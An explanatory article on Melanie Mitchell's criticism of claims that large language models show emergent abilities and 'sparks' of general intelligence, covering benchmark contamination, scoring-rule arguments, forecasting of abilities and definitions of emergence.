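# Melanie Mitchell's criticism of "emergent abilities" and the "Sparks of AGI" paper

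## What did AI researchers claim, and who is Melanie Mitchell?

Melanie Mitchell is a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico that studies complex systems, whose many simple parts interact to produce behaviour that none has alone. She is a prominent critic of how AI researchers describe and test large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. She has directed much of her criticism at two claims. In 2022 a group of researchers, most of them at Google, wrote that LLMs gain new abilities abruptly and unpredictably as they grow. In March 2023 a group at Microsoft wrote that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, showed "sparks" of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, machine intelligence as broad as a person's.

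### Language models, scale and benchmarks

An LLM is a neural network, a program loosely inspired by the brain that uses layers of simulated neurons to turn an input into an output. Mitchell explains the training in *Jagged Intelligence* (2026), an essay for The Yale Review. The network receives a stretch of text with the last word missing and gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he", the word *deserved* should get a high probability and *grapes* a very low one. A separate program then adjusts the strengths of the connections between neurons (called parameters or weights) to make the correct word more probable. After a vast number of these steps, the network can write fluent prose. Developers then train it further, partly by having human workers pick the best of several answers, so that it follows instructions,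 holds a conversation and refuses dangerous requests.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists three components of scale: the amount of computation used in training, the number of parameters and the size of the training data. GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, had about 175 billion parameters. The usual measure of a model's error is its cross-entropy loss, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. By 2022 researchers knew that this loss falls along a smooth curve as models grow, a pattern that has held over more than seven orders of magnitude. A laboratory could therefore train some small models, extend the curve, and forecast how well a far larger one would predict text. It was much harder to forecast which tasks the larger model could do, such as adding two numbers or answering questions in Persian.

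Researchers score and compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. One popular benchmark, GSM8K, consists of more than eight thousand primary-school arithmetic problems. The score is normally the share of correct answers, and it is evidence of arithmetic ability only if the questions were not in the model's training data. This is hard to guarantee when a system has been trained on much of the public internet, including exam papers and model answers. If the training data includes test questions or close variants of them, the benchmark is said to be contaminated, and its scores reflect memorization to an unknown degree.

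The best-known example involves GPT-4. Shortly after its release, Horace He, a machine-learning engineer, tested it on easy problems from Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests. It solved 10 out of 10 problems posted before 2021 and 0 out of 10 posted after, as Heaven (2023) reported in *Large language models aren't people*. The sample was small, and the later problems might have been harder. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who write about exaggerated claims for AI, tested GPT-4 on problems from different points in 2021, because its training data ended in September of that year. In AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* (2023), they reported that it regularly solved easy problems from before 5 September and none from after 12 September. The site's easy problems are very unlikely to have become that much harder within a week. Given only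 a problem's title, GPT-4 also produced a link to the contest it came from, though the model had no internet access.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that OpenAI's own published Codeforces result was poor and based on recent problems, so contamination had not inflated it. They worried about the other tests in OpenAI's announcement, because outside programming they knew of no clean way to separate old questions from new ones by date.

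Researchers have since adopted the comparison as a testing method. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023) applied it on a large scale to Codeforces and to Project Euler, which has published mathematical programming problems since 2001. In *LiveCodeBench Pro*, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) responded to reports that LLMs now outperformed elite human programmers by building a benchmark from contest problems, which they keep updating to make contamination less likely. GPT-4's zero out of ten is a result for a 2023 model on a particular test and does not establish a limit on LLMs in general.

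### The two claims

Wei and colleagues define an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, so nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results. On a graph of performance against scale, the line stays flat near the level of random guessing, then turns sharply upward at some size. One of their examples is three-digit addition in the GPT-3 family, where the turn comes at about 13 billion parameters. They also called tasks that the models of 2022 still failed "prime candidates for future emergence". If they were right, more scale would bring more abilities, but developers would learn which ones only after paying for the training. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of later research, still starts from this definition, although it also has a section on whether emergent abilities really exist.

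A Microsoft team under Sébastien Bubeck, who led the company's Machine Learning Foundations group, wrote "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence: Early experiments with GPT-4". According to BigDATAwire's *Has GPT-4 Ignited the Fuse of Artificial General Intelligence?* (2023), the team had worked for six months with an unrestricted version of GPT-4, before its fine-tuning for public release. They said it performed at human level on new and difficult tasks in fields from mathematics and coding to medicine and law. According to Synced's *Microsoft Does a Deep Dive on GPT-4, Finds “Sparks of AGI”* (2023), they proposed that it was an early version of an AGI system. Schreiner, in *Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the news site The Decoder, notes that they described GPT-4 as only a first step towards more general systems.

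People soon combined the two claims. The host of Microsoft's *AI Frontiers* podcast, introducing Bubeck, spoke of abilities that "emerge from the massive scale of GPT-4".

Part of the disagreement comes from AGI having no agreed definition. Bubeck's team took it to mean a system at the human level, which leaves open what that level consists of. In the Santa Fe Institute's *Looking at AGI through the lens of natural intelligence* (2026), Mitchell says that AI companies break intelligence down into small tasks, while cognitive scientists also count learning quickly from other people, seeing how tasks fit together, and intervening in the physical world. A system that succeeded at enough tasks would be AGI in the companies' sense, but a cognitive scientist could accept all of those successes and still think it premature to call the system AGI.

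### Mitchell's earlier work

Mitchell (not Margaret Mitchell, the AI ethics researcher) became interested in AI while teaching high school mathematics in New York, when she read *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter's book about how intelligence can arise from parts that are not intelligent. She recalls in the Santa Fe Institute's *Nature of Intelligence, Ep. 6* (2024) that Hofstadter did not answer her messages, and that she reached him only when she tried calling his office at ten in the evening. She joined his group and received her doctorate from the University of Michigan in 1990.

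Together they built Copycat, a program that solves analogies between strings of letters. In a typical problem, *abc* changes to *abd*, and the program has to change *ijk* in the same way. Most people answer *ijl*. But *ijd* also fits the example, if the rule is to replace the last letter with *d*, and so does *ijk*, if the rule is to replace every *c* with *d*, since *ijk* has no *c*. People pass over these answers because they see the change more abstractly, as replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. They see this after a single example, while machine learning usually needs a great many. Mitchell regards the ability to apply what one knows in a new situation, without retraining on masses of examples, as one of the hallmarks of intelligence, and much of her later testing of LLMs uses puzzles that require it.

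Her other field is complex systems. In the 1990s she worked with James Crutchfield on cellular automata, grids of simple cells that repeatedly update their states based on the states of their neighbours. They used a genetic algorithm, which improves rules through repeated selection, to find automata that could solve problems requiring information from the whole grid, although no single cell had access to it. The successful automata produced patterns that travelled across the grid and collided like particles, and the computation could be explained by following these particles instead of every cell. Mitchell told Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) that she and Crutchfield had thought of this as "emergent computation", and that she believes LLMs also contain emergent computations, which are not easy to find. She had also used the word for Copycat, in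 a 1990 paper with Hofstadter titled "The emergence of understanding in a computer model of concepts and analogy-making". When machine-learning researchers took up "emergence" in 2022, she had been working with the term for three decades, in a more demanding sense.

### The first-step fallacy

A year before that, Mitchell (2021) had asked in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* why her field keeps swinging between "AI springs" of confidence and investment and "AI winters" of disappointment. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, expected that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. By 1990 confidence in AI was so low that advisers told Mitchell to leave the words "artificial intelligence" off her job applications. She attributes the cycle in part to four fallacies in how people think about intelligence.

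The fallacy that matters most for the later dispute is the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence, so that any advance on a particular task is progress towards general intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this the first-step fallacy. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Mitchell gives three examples of systems that people hailed as such steps: the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson, and GPT-3. Like Hubert Dreyfus, she argues that the belief overlooks the obstacle of common sense, meaning basic knowledge of space, time, causes and other people, and the ability to use it in unfamiliar situations.

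Mitchell gives this argument only a few paragraphs, and the monkey illustrates it without proving it. Climbing and spaceflight are different kinds of activity, but whether LLMs' abilities differ in kind from general intelligence is the point in dispute. GPT-3 is also an awkward match for Deep Blue, which only plays chess. Given a few worked examples in its input, GPT-3 will attempt arithmetic, word puzzles or history questions without further training, which is breadth of some sort. The fallacy therefore cannot settle in advance whether GPT-4 was a step towards general intelligence, but it puts the burden of proof on those who say it was, since impressive results on separate tasks are not enough to establish it.

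In 2021, Mitchell said that machines could not transfer their brilliance to any domain other than the one they had trained on. When the mathematician Steven Strogatz reminded her of this in the Quanta interview, she said she had been talking about a program that played an Atari game. She acknowledged that she did not know how to talk about transfer for a system that has been "trained on everything", especially in a field like mathematics.

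### Timeline, 2022–2026

Mitchell's website lists her research papers from these years, and her newsletter covers new models as they appear. The main dates are below, alongside the events she was responding to.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2022 | Wei and colleagues publish their paper on emergent abilities. |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT. |
| March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4, and Bubeck's team publishes the "Sparks" paper. |
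| 2023 | Mitchell and David Krakauer review the debate over whether LLMs understand language. Her group also publishes ConceptARC, a set of abstract puzzles for testing people and machines. |
| 2024 | Martha Lewis and Mitchell test whether LLMs can still solve analogies when the puzzles take an unfamiliar form. |
| December 2024 | OpenAI's model o3 does extremely well on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a puzzle test on which Mitchell had said that same year that no machine came near people. |
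| October 2025 | Mitchell's group asks whether newer "reasoning" models solve such puzzles by humanlike abstraction. |
| 2026 | David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Mitchell publish a critique of emergence claims from the standpoint of complexity science. Mitchell also sets out six principles for testing AI systems. |
| By July 2026 | An AI model solves the unit distance problem, a long-open question posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. |

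### Her position in 2026

Mitchell disagrees with the enthusiasts mainly about how models do what they do and what a given test shows, and less about what models can do. She holds that benchmark scores are a poor guide to performance in the world, and that any internal world models LLMs may have are not like ours. In an interview with Riley (2026), in *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, she doubted that LLMs yet have the kind of world model a system needs to cope with novelty.

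She is much less sceptical about what the models can do. She told Riley that there are "die-hard AI haters" and that she is not one of them. In her Yale Review essay, she credits AI systems with gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and with help on long-standing problems in mathematics and biology. In the Quanta interview, she was willing to call the solution of Erdős's problem creative because it combined two areas of mathematics in an unexpected way. When Strogatz asked what had surprised her most in recent years, she said she "never would've dreamed" how far AI had come just by training on huge amounts of human language and images.

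## Did the "Sparks" experiments show general intelligence in GPT-4?

Most of the 155-page "Sparks" paper shows what Bubeck's team asked GPT-4 and what it produced. The requests included a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many primes, a program that judges a person's risk of diabetes from blood tests and other details, and a letter in Mahatma Gandhi's voice supporting an electron for US president. The researchers believed that the model had a "deep and flexible understanding" of human concepts and skills, according to a New York Times article that Khaleej Times reprinted as *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*.

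"Sparks of AGI" takes its definition of intelligence from a statement that 52 psychologists signed in 1994. The statement describes intelligence as a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, grasping complex ideas, and learning quickly and from experience. Microsoft says that the early, unrestricted GPT-4 tested for the paper was more powerful than the public version.

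### Improvised tasks instead of benchmarks

In the Microsoft podcast, Bubeck said his team had set benchmarks aside because tests written for people rest on many assumptions about the test-taker. GPT-4 passed mock job interviews for software engineers, and on the Amazon interview it outscored every human user of the website that ran it. But Bubeck thought it would be misleading to conclude that Amazon could hire GPT-4. The interview does not test whether candidates remember the previous day, because nearly all people do, but GPT-4 began each session with no memory of earlier ones.

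Contamination was another reason, because Bubeck did not know what OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on. BIG-bench, a collection of around 200 tests, contains a hidden code that a model should know only if the collection was in its training data, and GPT-4 knew the code. Bubeck added that the existing benchmarks were too easy for GPT-4 and could not score open-ended work. For example, a model's film review that differs from the one in the test set may be worse or better.

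The team therefore made up tasks whose answers were unlikely to be online. This lowers the risk that the model had memorized an answer, but other examiners would choose other tasks, the person who thought of the question also judges the answer, and a reader cannot tell how often the model would fail if asked again. As Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University pointed out in the Khaleej Times article, the team concedes in its introduction that it relied on informal, personal judgement and might fall short of strict scientific standards. Sap thought that big companies were turning the research paper into a "PR pitch".

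### The unicorn and the eggs

The test that won Bubeck over was inspired by his three-year-old daughter's love of unicorns. One night he asked GPT-4 to draw one in TikZ, a language for producing diagrams from code. The drawing was a crude arrangement of geometric shapes, but it had the right parts, and Bubeck was fairly sure that nobody had put a TikZ unicorn online. His team then altered the code heavily, deleted the horn, and asked GPT-4 to make the code draw a complete unicorn again.

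According to Eisenstein's *A test of artificial intelligence*, adding a horn seemed to require GPT-4 to identify the code that drew the head, determine where the horn should go and at what angle, and change the code to match. GPT-4 succeeded, and Bubeck called this "undeniable evidence that reasoning is happening in those systems".

The horn test is much better evidence than the drawing alone. A model could reproduce a memorized drawing, but the altered code did not exist until the researchers made it, so GPT-4 must have connected shapes in unfamiliar code with parts of an animal. Whether that counts as reasoning depends on how the model made the connection. It might have used something like an internal picture of a unicorn or relied on regularities in other people's code for drawing simple figures. One correct drawing fits both explanations. A fuller test would use many altered drawings,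 sometimes ask for a missing tail or a horn on a cow, and report failures as well as successes.

In another test, GPT-4 had to explain how to stack nine eggs, a book, a bottle, a nail and a laptop so that nothing would fall. It proposed arranging the eggs on the book in three rows, with space between them, and laying the laptop on top to give the next layer a flat, rigid surface. The eggs are the difficult part, and the solution is clever because nine eggs in a grid can share a weight that would topple or crush a single one. The problem seems to be new, but nobody can check this without the training data.

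Heaven reported in August 2023 that Mitchell had given GPT-4 her own stacking problem, with a toothpick, a bowl of pudding, a glass of water and a marshmallow. GPT-4 suggested sticking the toothpick in the pudding and the marshmallow on the toothpick, then balancing the full glass of water on the marshmallow. It warned that the stack "may not be very stable".

Mitchell's test was also a single trial. She had no access to the model in the paper, and if Microsoft is right that the public version was weaker, her result does not refute the team's. But if success depends on which household objects the examiner picks, one good answer is weak evidence of a general grasp of how objects behave. Readers would need to know how often GPT-4 succeeds across many such problems, which neither Bubeck's example nor Mitchell's can show.

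### Mitchell's objections and the pause letter

In a newsletter post, *Thoughts on a Crazy Week in AI News* (2023), Mitchell explained why she had not signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. She agreed with some of the letter, including its call to make existing systems safer and more transparent. But the letter stated as fact that AI systems "are now becoming human-competitive at general tasks", citing the "Sparks" paper. She did not accept the paper as support for "such a huge claim", and she worried that signing would feed the hype.

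Her main complaint was that the experiments were "unreproducible and un-probe-able", because researchers outside Microsoft and OpenAI had neither the version of GPT-4 that the team tested nor its training data. They therefore couldn't run the horn test a hundred times, vary it, or tell how new the tasks were to the model. Bubeck didn't know what was in the training data either. That was a good reason to distrust benchmarks, but it also weakens any claim that an improvised task was new to the model. Outsiders couldn't simply use a later GPT-4 instead, because, as Eisenstein notes, some researchers say its performance had changed considerably from version to version.

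Mitchell also described the Microsoft researchers as "hardly unbiased sources". Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. A financial interest makes independent checks more important, though it does not make a result false. In this case, outsiders could not carry out those checks.

Even if the results were robust, she wrote, they would be hard to interpret. She did not elaborate in the post, but the podcast illustrates the difficulty. Bubeck hypothesized there that training a network to predict the next word had produced intelligence because GPT-4's data was so large and varied that intelligence was the only structure unifying it. The system therefore had to become intelligent to make sense of the data. This hypothesis is about what happens inside the model, but the paper's tests examine only its output.

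Bubeck did describe a better-controlled experiment, which his group had run on small networks a year earlier. They trained one network to solve systems of linear equations with three variables, and another on the same equations plus the text of Wikipedia. Only the second could solve problems with four or five variables, which is evidence that varied data can help a network learn a more general method. Comparing the two networks isolates a cause, which no conversation with GPT-4 can do, but it does not establish that GPT-4 became intelligent in the same way.

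Some of Bubeck's other evidence was much weaker. To support his view that GPT-4 understood other people's thoughts about as well as an adult does, he told a story about the advice it had given him after an argument with his wife. Speaking of the Turing test, Mitchell told Eisenstein that "getting impressions" of a program by interacting with it is not a robust way to evaluate it.

Mitchell also objected to the term AGI, one of the "ill-defined hype-y terms" that she thought prevented the public, and even researchers, from making sense of what AI systems could do. The same week, Senator Chris Murphy tweeted that ChatGPT "taught itself to do advanced chemistry". Mitchell replied that every sentence of his tweet was incorrect. ChatGPT had learned from data that included plenty of chemistry, and in her view it contained no agent that could decide to teach itself anything. Murphy complained that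 experts were shaming politicians over terminology, and Mitchell later wished she had been more polite.

Bubeck and Peter Lee, who led research at Microsoft, told the Times that they had been unsure how to describe GPT-4's behaviour and chose "Sparks of AGI" hoping to make other researchers curious. In saying so, they largely conceded Mitchell's point about the term. Bubeck's other views were also closer to hers than the title suggests. He warned in the podcast that anthropomorphizing such systems is "a big danger", and he accepted the host's suggestion that GPT-4 was AGI only in a "lowercase" sense, because it lacked memory and could not easily learn new concepts. He does not respond to Mitchell by name in the podcast or in either article.

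### What would have counted against "sparks"?

The team also reported failures. Bubeck's favourite example gave GPT-4 the sum 3 × 7 + 21 × 27 and asked which single digit to change so that the total would change in a specified way. A person would try one change after another. GPT-4 picked a digit more or less at random, and when its choice turned out wrong, it made more mistakes to justify the first. An LLM produces each new word from all the text before it, including its own errors, and GPT-4 could not go back and revise them. It also failed to solve a Sudoku puzzle, and it still invented facts, such as the wrong gate for the McDonald's at Seattle's airport.

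These failures matter because the definition of intelligence the team had adopted includes both planning and learning from experience. GPT-4 was poor at planning, and it could not retain anything from one session to the next. The team treated these as the limitations of an early and incomplete system. But if every failure can be explained that way while every success counts as a spark, it is hard to think of a result that would have counted against the claim. Individual tests could still have gone badly. If GPT-4 had put the unicorn's horn on its tail, Bubeck would have lost his favourite evidence. But the team did not say which failures, or how many, would have made them give up the title.

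Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, made this complaint within a day or so of the paper's release. He called the claim "entirely open to interpretation" and asked whether a calculator or Siri might also count as an early, incomplete AGI. The comparison is unfair because GPT-4 can do many more kinds of task than a calculator, but "Sparks" gave no criterion that would exclude a calculator.

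The claim can be made testable. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that psychologists have had a measurable notion of general intelligence since 1904, when Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Principal component analysis measures the strength of this pattern by finding the weighted combination of test scores that captures the most variation between test-takers. In people, this combination typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation.

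Krakauer, Mitchell's colleague at the Santa Fe Institute, gathered the scores of 39 models on 14 benchmarks. Nineteen of the models had complete results on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and science. Their scores on the different tests rose and fell together, and a single combination of the scores accounted for 90% of the variation. Unrelated scores would have been evidence against a general ability. On a scale where the weakest of these 19 models scored 0 and the strongest 100, GPT-4 scored 58.

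This is only limited support for Bubeck. The correlation describes the whole group of models, weak and strong alike, so it cannot show that any one of them is intelligent. Krakauer also names causes other than a shared mechanism of reasoning. Newer models tend to be better at everything, and all of the models train on overlapping data. He reports that the pattern weakened after September 2024, when models trained to reason step by step arrived, but that finding rests on four models. A larger study he cites, by Ilić and Gignac, covered 591 models and found a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variation. They thought the tests measured achievement more than intelligence.

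### The theorems of 2026

Bubeck named one result that he thought would settle the matter. In March 2023 he said that GPT-4 could not prove theorems that humans did not know how to prove, and that once a system could, there would be "just no ambiguity". He imagined GPT-5 proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. In his example, the proof might be written in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step, yet rely on concepts that no human could understand.

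By the end of 2024 he had moved to OpenAI. In Simons Institute's *Debate* (2024), he debated Tom McCoy of Yale University on whether the existing way of scaling LLMs was enough to produce the new proof techniques needed for major open conjectures. The motion's example was P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems whose solutions are easy to check are not easy to solve. Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025) describes another debate, in which he and the linguist Emily Bender took opposing sides on whether chatbots really understand.

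P ≠ NP is still unproved, but AI has since done the kind of thing Bubeck described. In September 2026, Live Science reported in "Why would you ruin your career?" that OpenAI had published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down and produce infinite speeds. About 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations can break down this way when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November.

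None of this shows that GPT-4 had general intelligence in 2023. It failed Bubeck's test, as he said at the time, and the systems that passed it are far stronger. The results do support his more modest claim that GPT-4 was a first step towards more capable systems. They also count against using the first-step fallacy to dismiss LLMs in mathematics, where they have since advanced far beyond that first step.

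In the Quanta Magazine interview of July 2026, Mitchell discussed an earlier result, a model's solution to Erdős's unit distance problem. The problem asks how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. She called the solution creative but said that nobody knew how the model had found it. It reminded her of an early discovery program by Douglas Lenat, which she thought was called EURISKO. That program generated hundreds of combinations of ideas, most of them junk, and a person had to pick out the interesting ones. She wanted to know how much text the new model had generated, how many wrong paths it had taken, and how it had recognized the right one.

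Her last question has a plausible partial answer in the case of theorems. A proof checker can reject faulty proofs automatically, so a system can try many approaches without a person sorting through them. But this also supports Mitchell's doubt about whether success in mathematics will carry over to other fields. She compared that success with Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, which did not necessarily lead anywhere else, and noted that physics has many open-ended questions that nobody has formulated well and that have no proof to construct. The comparison, like her earlier pairing of Deep Blue with GPT-3, leaves out how much else LLMs can do. Still, they do most of it without a checker that can certify each answer, so their record in mathematics is a poor guide to how reliable they will be elsewhere.

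A computer-checked proof avoids two of Mitchell's objections from 2023. Anyone can run the checker without access to the model, and the result's validity does not depend on whether the company publishing it stands to profit. It does not answer her complaint about the term AGI, because a theorem does not define general intelligence. Such results can also still be hard to interpret, and the Navier–Stokes result has already led to a dispute. According to Live Science, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, while OpenAI denies having seen that work. The proof is correct either way, but outsiders would need the AI system's training data, its prompts and a record of its failed attempts to find out how much of the idea came from the system.

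## Do new abilities in larger models count as emergence?

The evidence for emergent abilities is easier to check than the "Sparks" experiments because it consists of test scores for whole families of models. In *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell cite scores for three-digit addition. A model with 6 billion parameters got about 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

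Wei and colleagues found a similar jump in Google's LaMDA, at 68 billion parameters. They also cite Word in Context, which tests whether a model understands what a word means in a given sentence. GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size, and its developers suggested that the network's design or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM kept the same basic design and rose above chance at 540 billion parameters. GPT-3's failure was therefore poor evidence that models of this design could not do the task.

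"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" says that the scale at which an ability appears can vary. On 14 tasks, a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM did better than chance while the larger GPT-3 and LaMDA did not, possibly because PaLM's training data was better.

### Can the scoring rule create the jump?

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that emergent abilities might be a "mirage". An addition problem normally earns a point only if every digit is right. If a model gets each digit right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it gets all *L* digits right with probability *p* to the power *L*. With five digits, a per-digit accuracy of 0.5 gives a score of 3%, and 0.9 gives 59%. A model whose per-digit accuracy rises steadily will therefore seem to fail for a long time and then improve quickly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes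 this objection but still defines emergent abilities as Wei did.

The same arithmetic, applied in reverse to the addition scores, gives an estimate of per-digit accuracy. If every answer had three digits, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% would correspond to per-digit accuracies of about 22%, 43% and 93%. Roughly doubling the model's size raised per-digit accuracy by 21 points, and then making it thirteen times larger raised it by another 50, so on these assumptions there was no sudden acceleration.

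Schaeffer's team tested the idea by rescoring GPT-3's answers, counting how many tokens (words or fragments of text) would have to change to make each answer correct. Scored this way, performance rose smoothly with model size instead of jumping. They also added more questions, because a short test can't distinguish a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts from one that never succeeds. With the longer test, they found that even the small models did better than chance.

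Two scoring rules, exact matching and multiple choice, accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-bench, which Wei had drawn on. The multiple-choice rule gives full credit if the model rates the correct option most probable and no credit otherwise. When the team scored LaMDA on the probability it gave the correct option, its jumps in performance disappeared too. They also produced an "emergent" ability in a small image classifier by counting it as successful only when it classified several images in a row correctly. They did not claim that LLMs could never have emergent abilities.

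Wei and colleagues had themselves warned that exact matching could hide gradual improvement. The following year, Wei replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that exact matching is often the right test. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. He argued that 37 may be closer than −2.591, but giving it partial credit is arbitrary and shows little about whether the model can add. He also noted that even the smooth measure had a large kink in its trend on one task, transliterating from the phonetic alphabet.

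Wei is right that a calculator with 90% accuracy on each digit would be useless for long sums, so a jump in whole-answer accuracy can matter a lot to users. But Schaeffer's results remove much of the reason to think something abrupt happened inside the model. Wei's best remaining argument was about prediction. He had seen no substantial evidence that smooth measures could forecast exact-match scores, and he said some behaviours were unpredictable even from models trained with half the computation.

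### Forecasting the jumps

Performance on specific tasks was still difficult to forecast in early 2026. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes such forecasts as much noisier and less reliable than forecasts of a model's error in predicting text. One cause is chance in training. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports on many networks trained independently to add, from different random starting points, and then tested on longer numbers than those in their training. At many sizes, the networks fell into two clusters, one that performed well and one that performed poorly. A developer who trains one network of each size may therefore see a sudden jump only because the larger network landed in the better cluster.

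Later that year, in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) showed models an expert's solution and measured how well they predicted each step. A model that cannot yet solve a problem may still give the crucial steps a high probability. Using these measurements roughly halved the error in forecasting a model's accuracy later in its training run, after 18 times as much computation.

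van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, gave small models help instead. They revealed part of a worked solution, hid some of its words, or let a stronger model influence the choice of each word. Even models that scored near zero without help then scored above zero, and their accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of help. More help had much the same effect as more scale. In its simplest form, their law for accuracy is

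σ(*aC* + *bH* + *c*), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*).

Here *C* is the logarithm of the model's scale, *H* is the amount of help, and *a*, *b* and *c* are constants fitted to the small models. The full version adds a floor and a ceiling. Setting *H* to zero gives a forecast for a large model working without help.

In one test, they used models trained with at most 10²⁰ arithmetic operations to forecast how a model trained with a thousand times more would score on GSM8K, a set of primary-school arithmetic problems. The larger model scored 25.9%. Their forecast was within 3 percentage points of that score, while an ordinary forecast from the same small models missed by 13. Across several model families and three benchmarks, their method reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. Two of the researchers, Percy Liang and Tatsunori Hashimoto, had also co-written Wei's paper.

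This largely answers Wei's question about prediction, at least for the tasks tested. It also weakens the second half of his team's definition, that emergent abilities "cannot be predicted" from smaller models. But the method needs a test for the ability and, in most versions, worked solutions, so it cannot predict an ability that nobody has thought to test. Wei had stressed that the full range of abilities was unknown for that reason.

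### Emergence as reorganization

In a paper published in 2026, which first appeared as a preprint in 2025, David Krakauer, John Krakauer (a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University) and Mitchell argue that even a real and surprising jump would not be enough for emergence. Their objection differs from that of Schaeffer, who doubted that the jumps were real.

Krakauer and colleagues' standard example is a fluid. A physicist could in principle describe water by tracking the position and momentum of every molecule. Fluid dynamics instead uses a few bulk quantities, such as mass and pressure, and still predicts how the water will flow. This replacement of many detailed variables with a few summary ones is called coarse-graining. For Krakauer and colleagues, the minimum evidence of emergence is a coarse-graining that gives a shorter description of the system and still predicts its behaviour.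 Emergence in this sense doesn't have to be abrupt. In an LLM, the summary variables would have to describe mechanisms inside the network, so that a researcher could explain its behaviour without following every weight.

They list five conditions and say that "emergence" typically applies when at least some of them hold.

| Condition | What it means | Their view of the evidence in neural networks |
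|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Adding components produces a new internal organization with a simpler description. | One study links a drop in error to a new internal representation of syntax. |
| Criticality | The system changes rapidly, as in a phase transition, and the new state has a new description. | It is unclear whether LLM abilities have distinct phases. |
| Compression | The system uses a compact internal representation to work better or more cheaply. | OthelloGPT, a network trained on a board game, is a possible case. |
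| Novel bases | The system finds a small "alphabet" of elements that it can combine to encode regularities. | Researchers know little about this in LLMs, though there are promising examples in other networks. |
| Generalization | What the system learned on one task helps it with different ones. | There is some evidence, but undisclosed training data makes it hard to judge. |

The comparison with phase transitions looks closer on a graph than it is. A physicist who heats water changes one quantity, its temperature, whereas "scale" in an LLM means billions of interdependent weights, an enormous body of text, or both.

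LLMs also differ from water in where their structure comes from. Krakauer and colleagues call physical emergence "knowledge-out", because simple parts following simple rules produce complex behaviour. Quartz, for instance, produces electricity under pressure although nobody designed its atoms to do so. Brains, economies and LLMs are "knowledge-in" systems, which take in structure from a complicated environment. Training adjusts every weight in an LLM individually, using text that already contains facts, rules and worked examples. Such systems can still have emergent properties. A flock of birds, for example, can avoid an obstacle because each bird responds in simple ways to its neighbours. But an LLM may perform well just because training has programmed the ability in piece by piece. Sudden improvement wouldn't rule this out, since an ordinary program also improves suddenly when someone adds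 the last component it needs to work.

The definition Mitchell's team uses is partly a choice. She and her two co-authors concede that emergence has no single accepted definition, and *Emergence* (2025), a review covering physics, biology, sociology and computer science, credits Wei's paper with making the idea of a phase transition in LLMs "concrete and rigorous". Both teams draw on "More Is Different" (1972), an essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. Wei's team took from it the idea that quantitative changes can produce qualitative ones, while Mitchell's took the need for new variables and laws at a higher level. Wei's team also said they were choosing one of many reasonable meanings, so preferring another doesn't show that their choice was a mistake.

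Their more important point is that a jump in test scores does not show that a network has reorganized itself, whether or not the jump counts as emergence. Wei's team invited that inference by calling the jumps phase transitions. But a sudden ability matters for forecasting whatever it is called. If a larger model might unexpectedly become able to help someone make a weapon, its developer needs a warning whether the cause is a new internal abstraction or a very large collection of memorized procedures.

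### OthelloGPT

OthelloGPT shows what evidence from inside a network can look like. In Othello, two players take turns placing tiles on an 8 × 8 board, and a player who surrounds the opponent's tiles flips them to their own colour. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network on 20 million sequences of legal moves, written as codes such as E3 or D3. Nothing in the data mentioned a board, colours or rules. The trained network proposed an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training, according to The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*

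Li's team trained probes to find out whether the network had formed an internal picture of the board. A probe is a small, separate program that uses the activity of the network's simulated neurons to predict what is on a given square. Linear probes, which can only add up weighted signals, did badly, but more powerful probes were right about 98% of the time.

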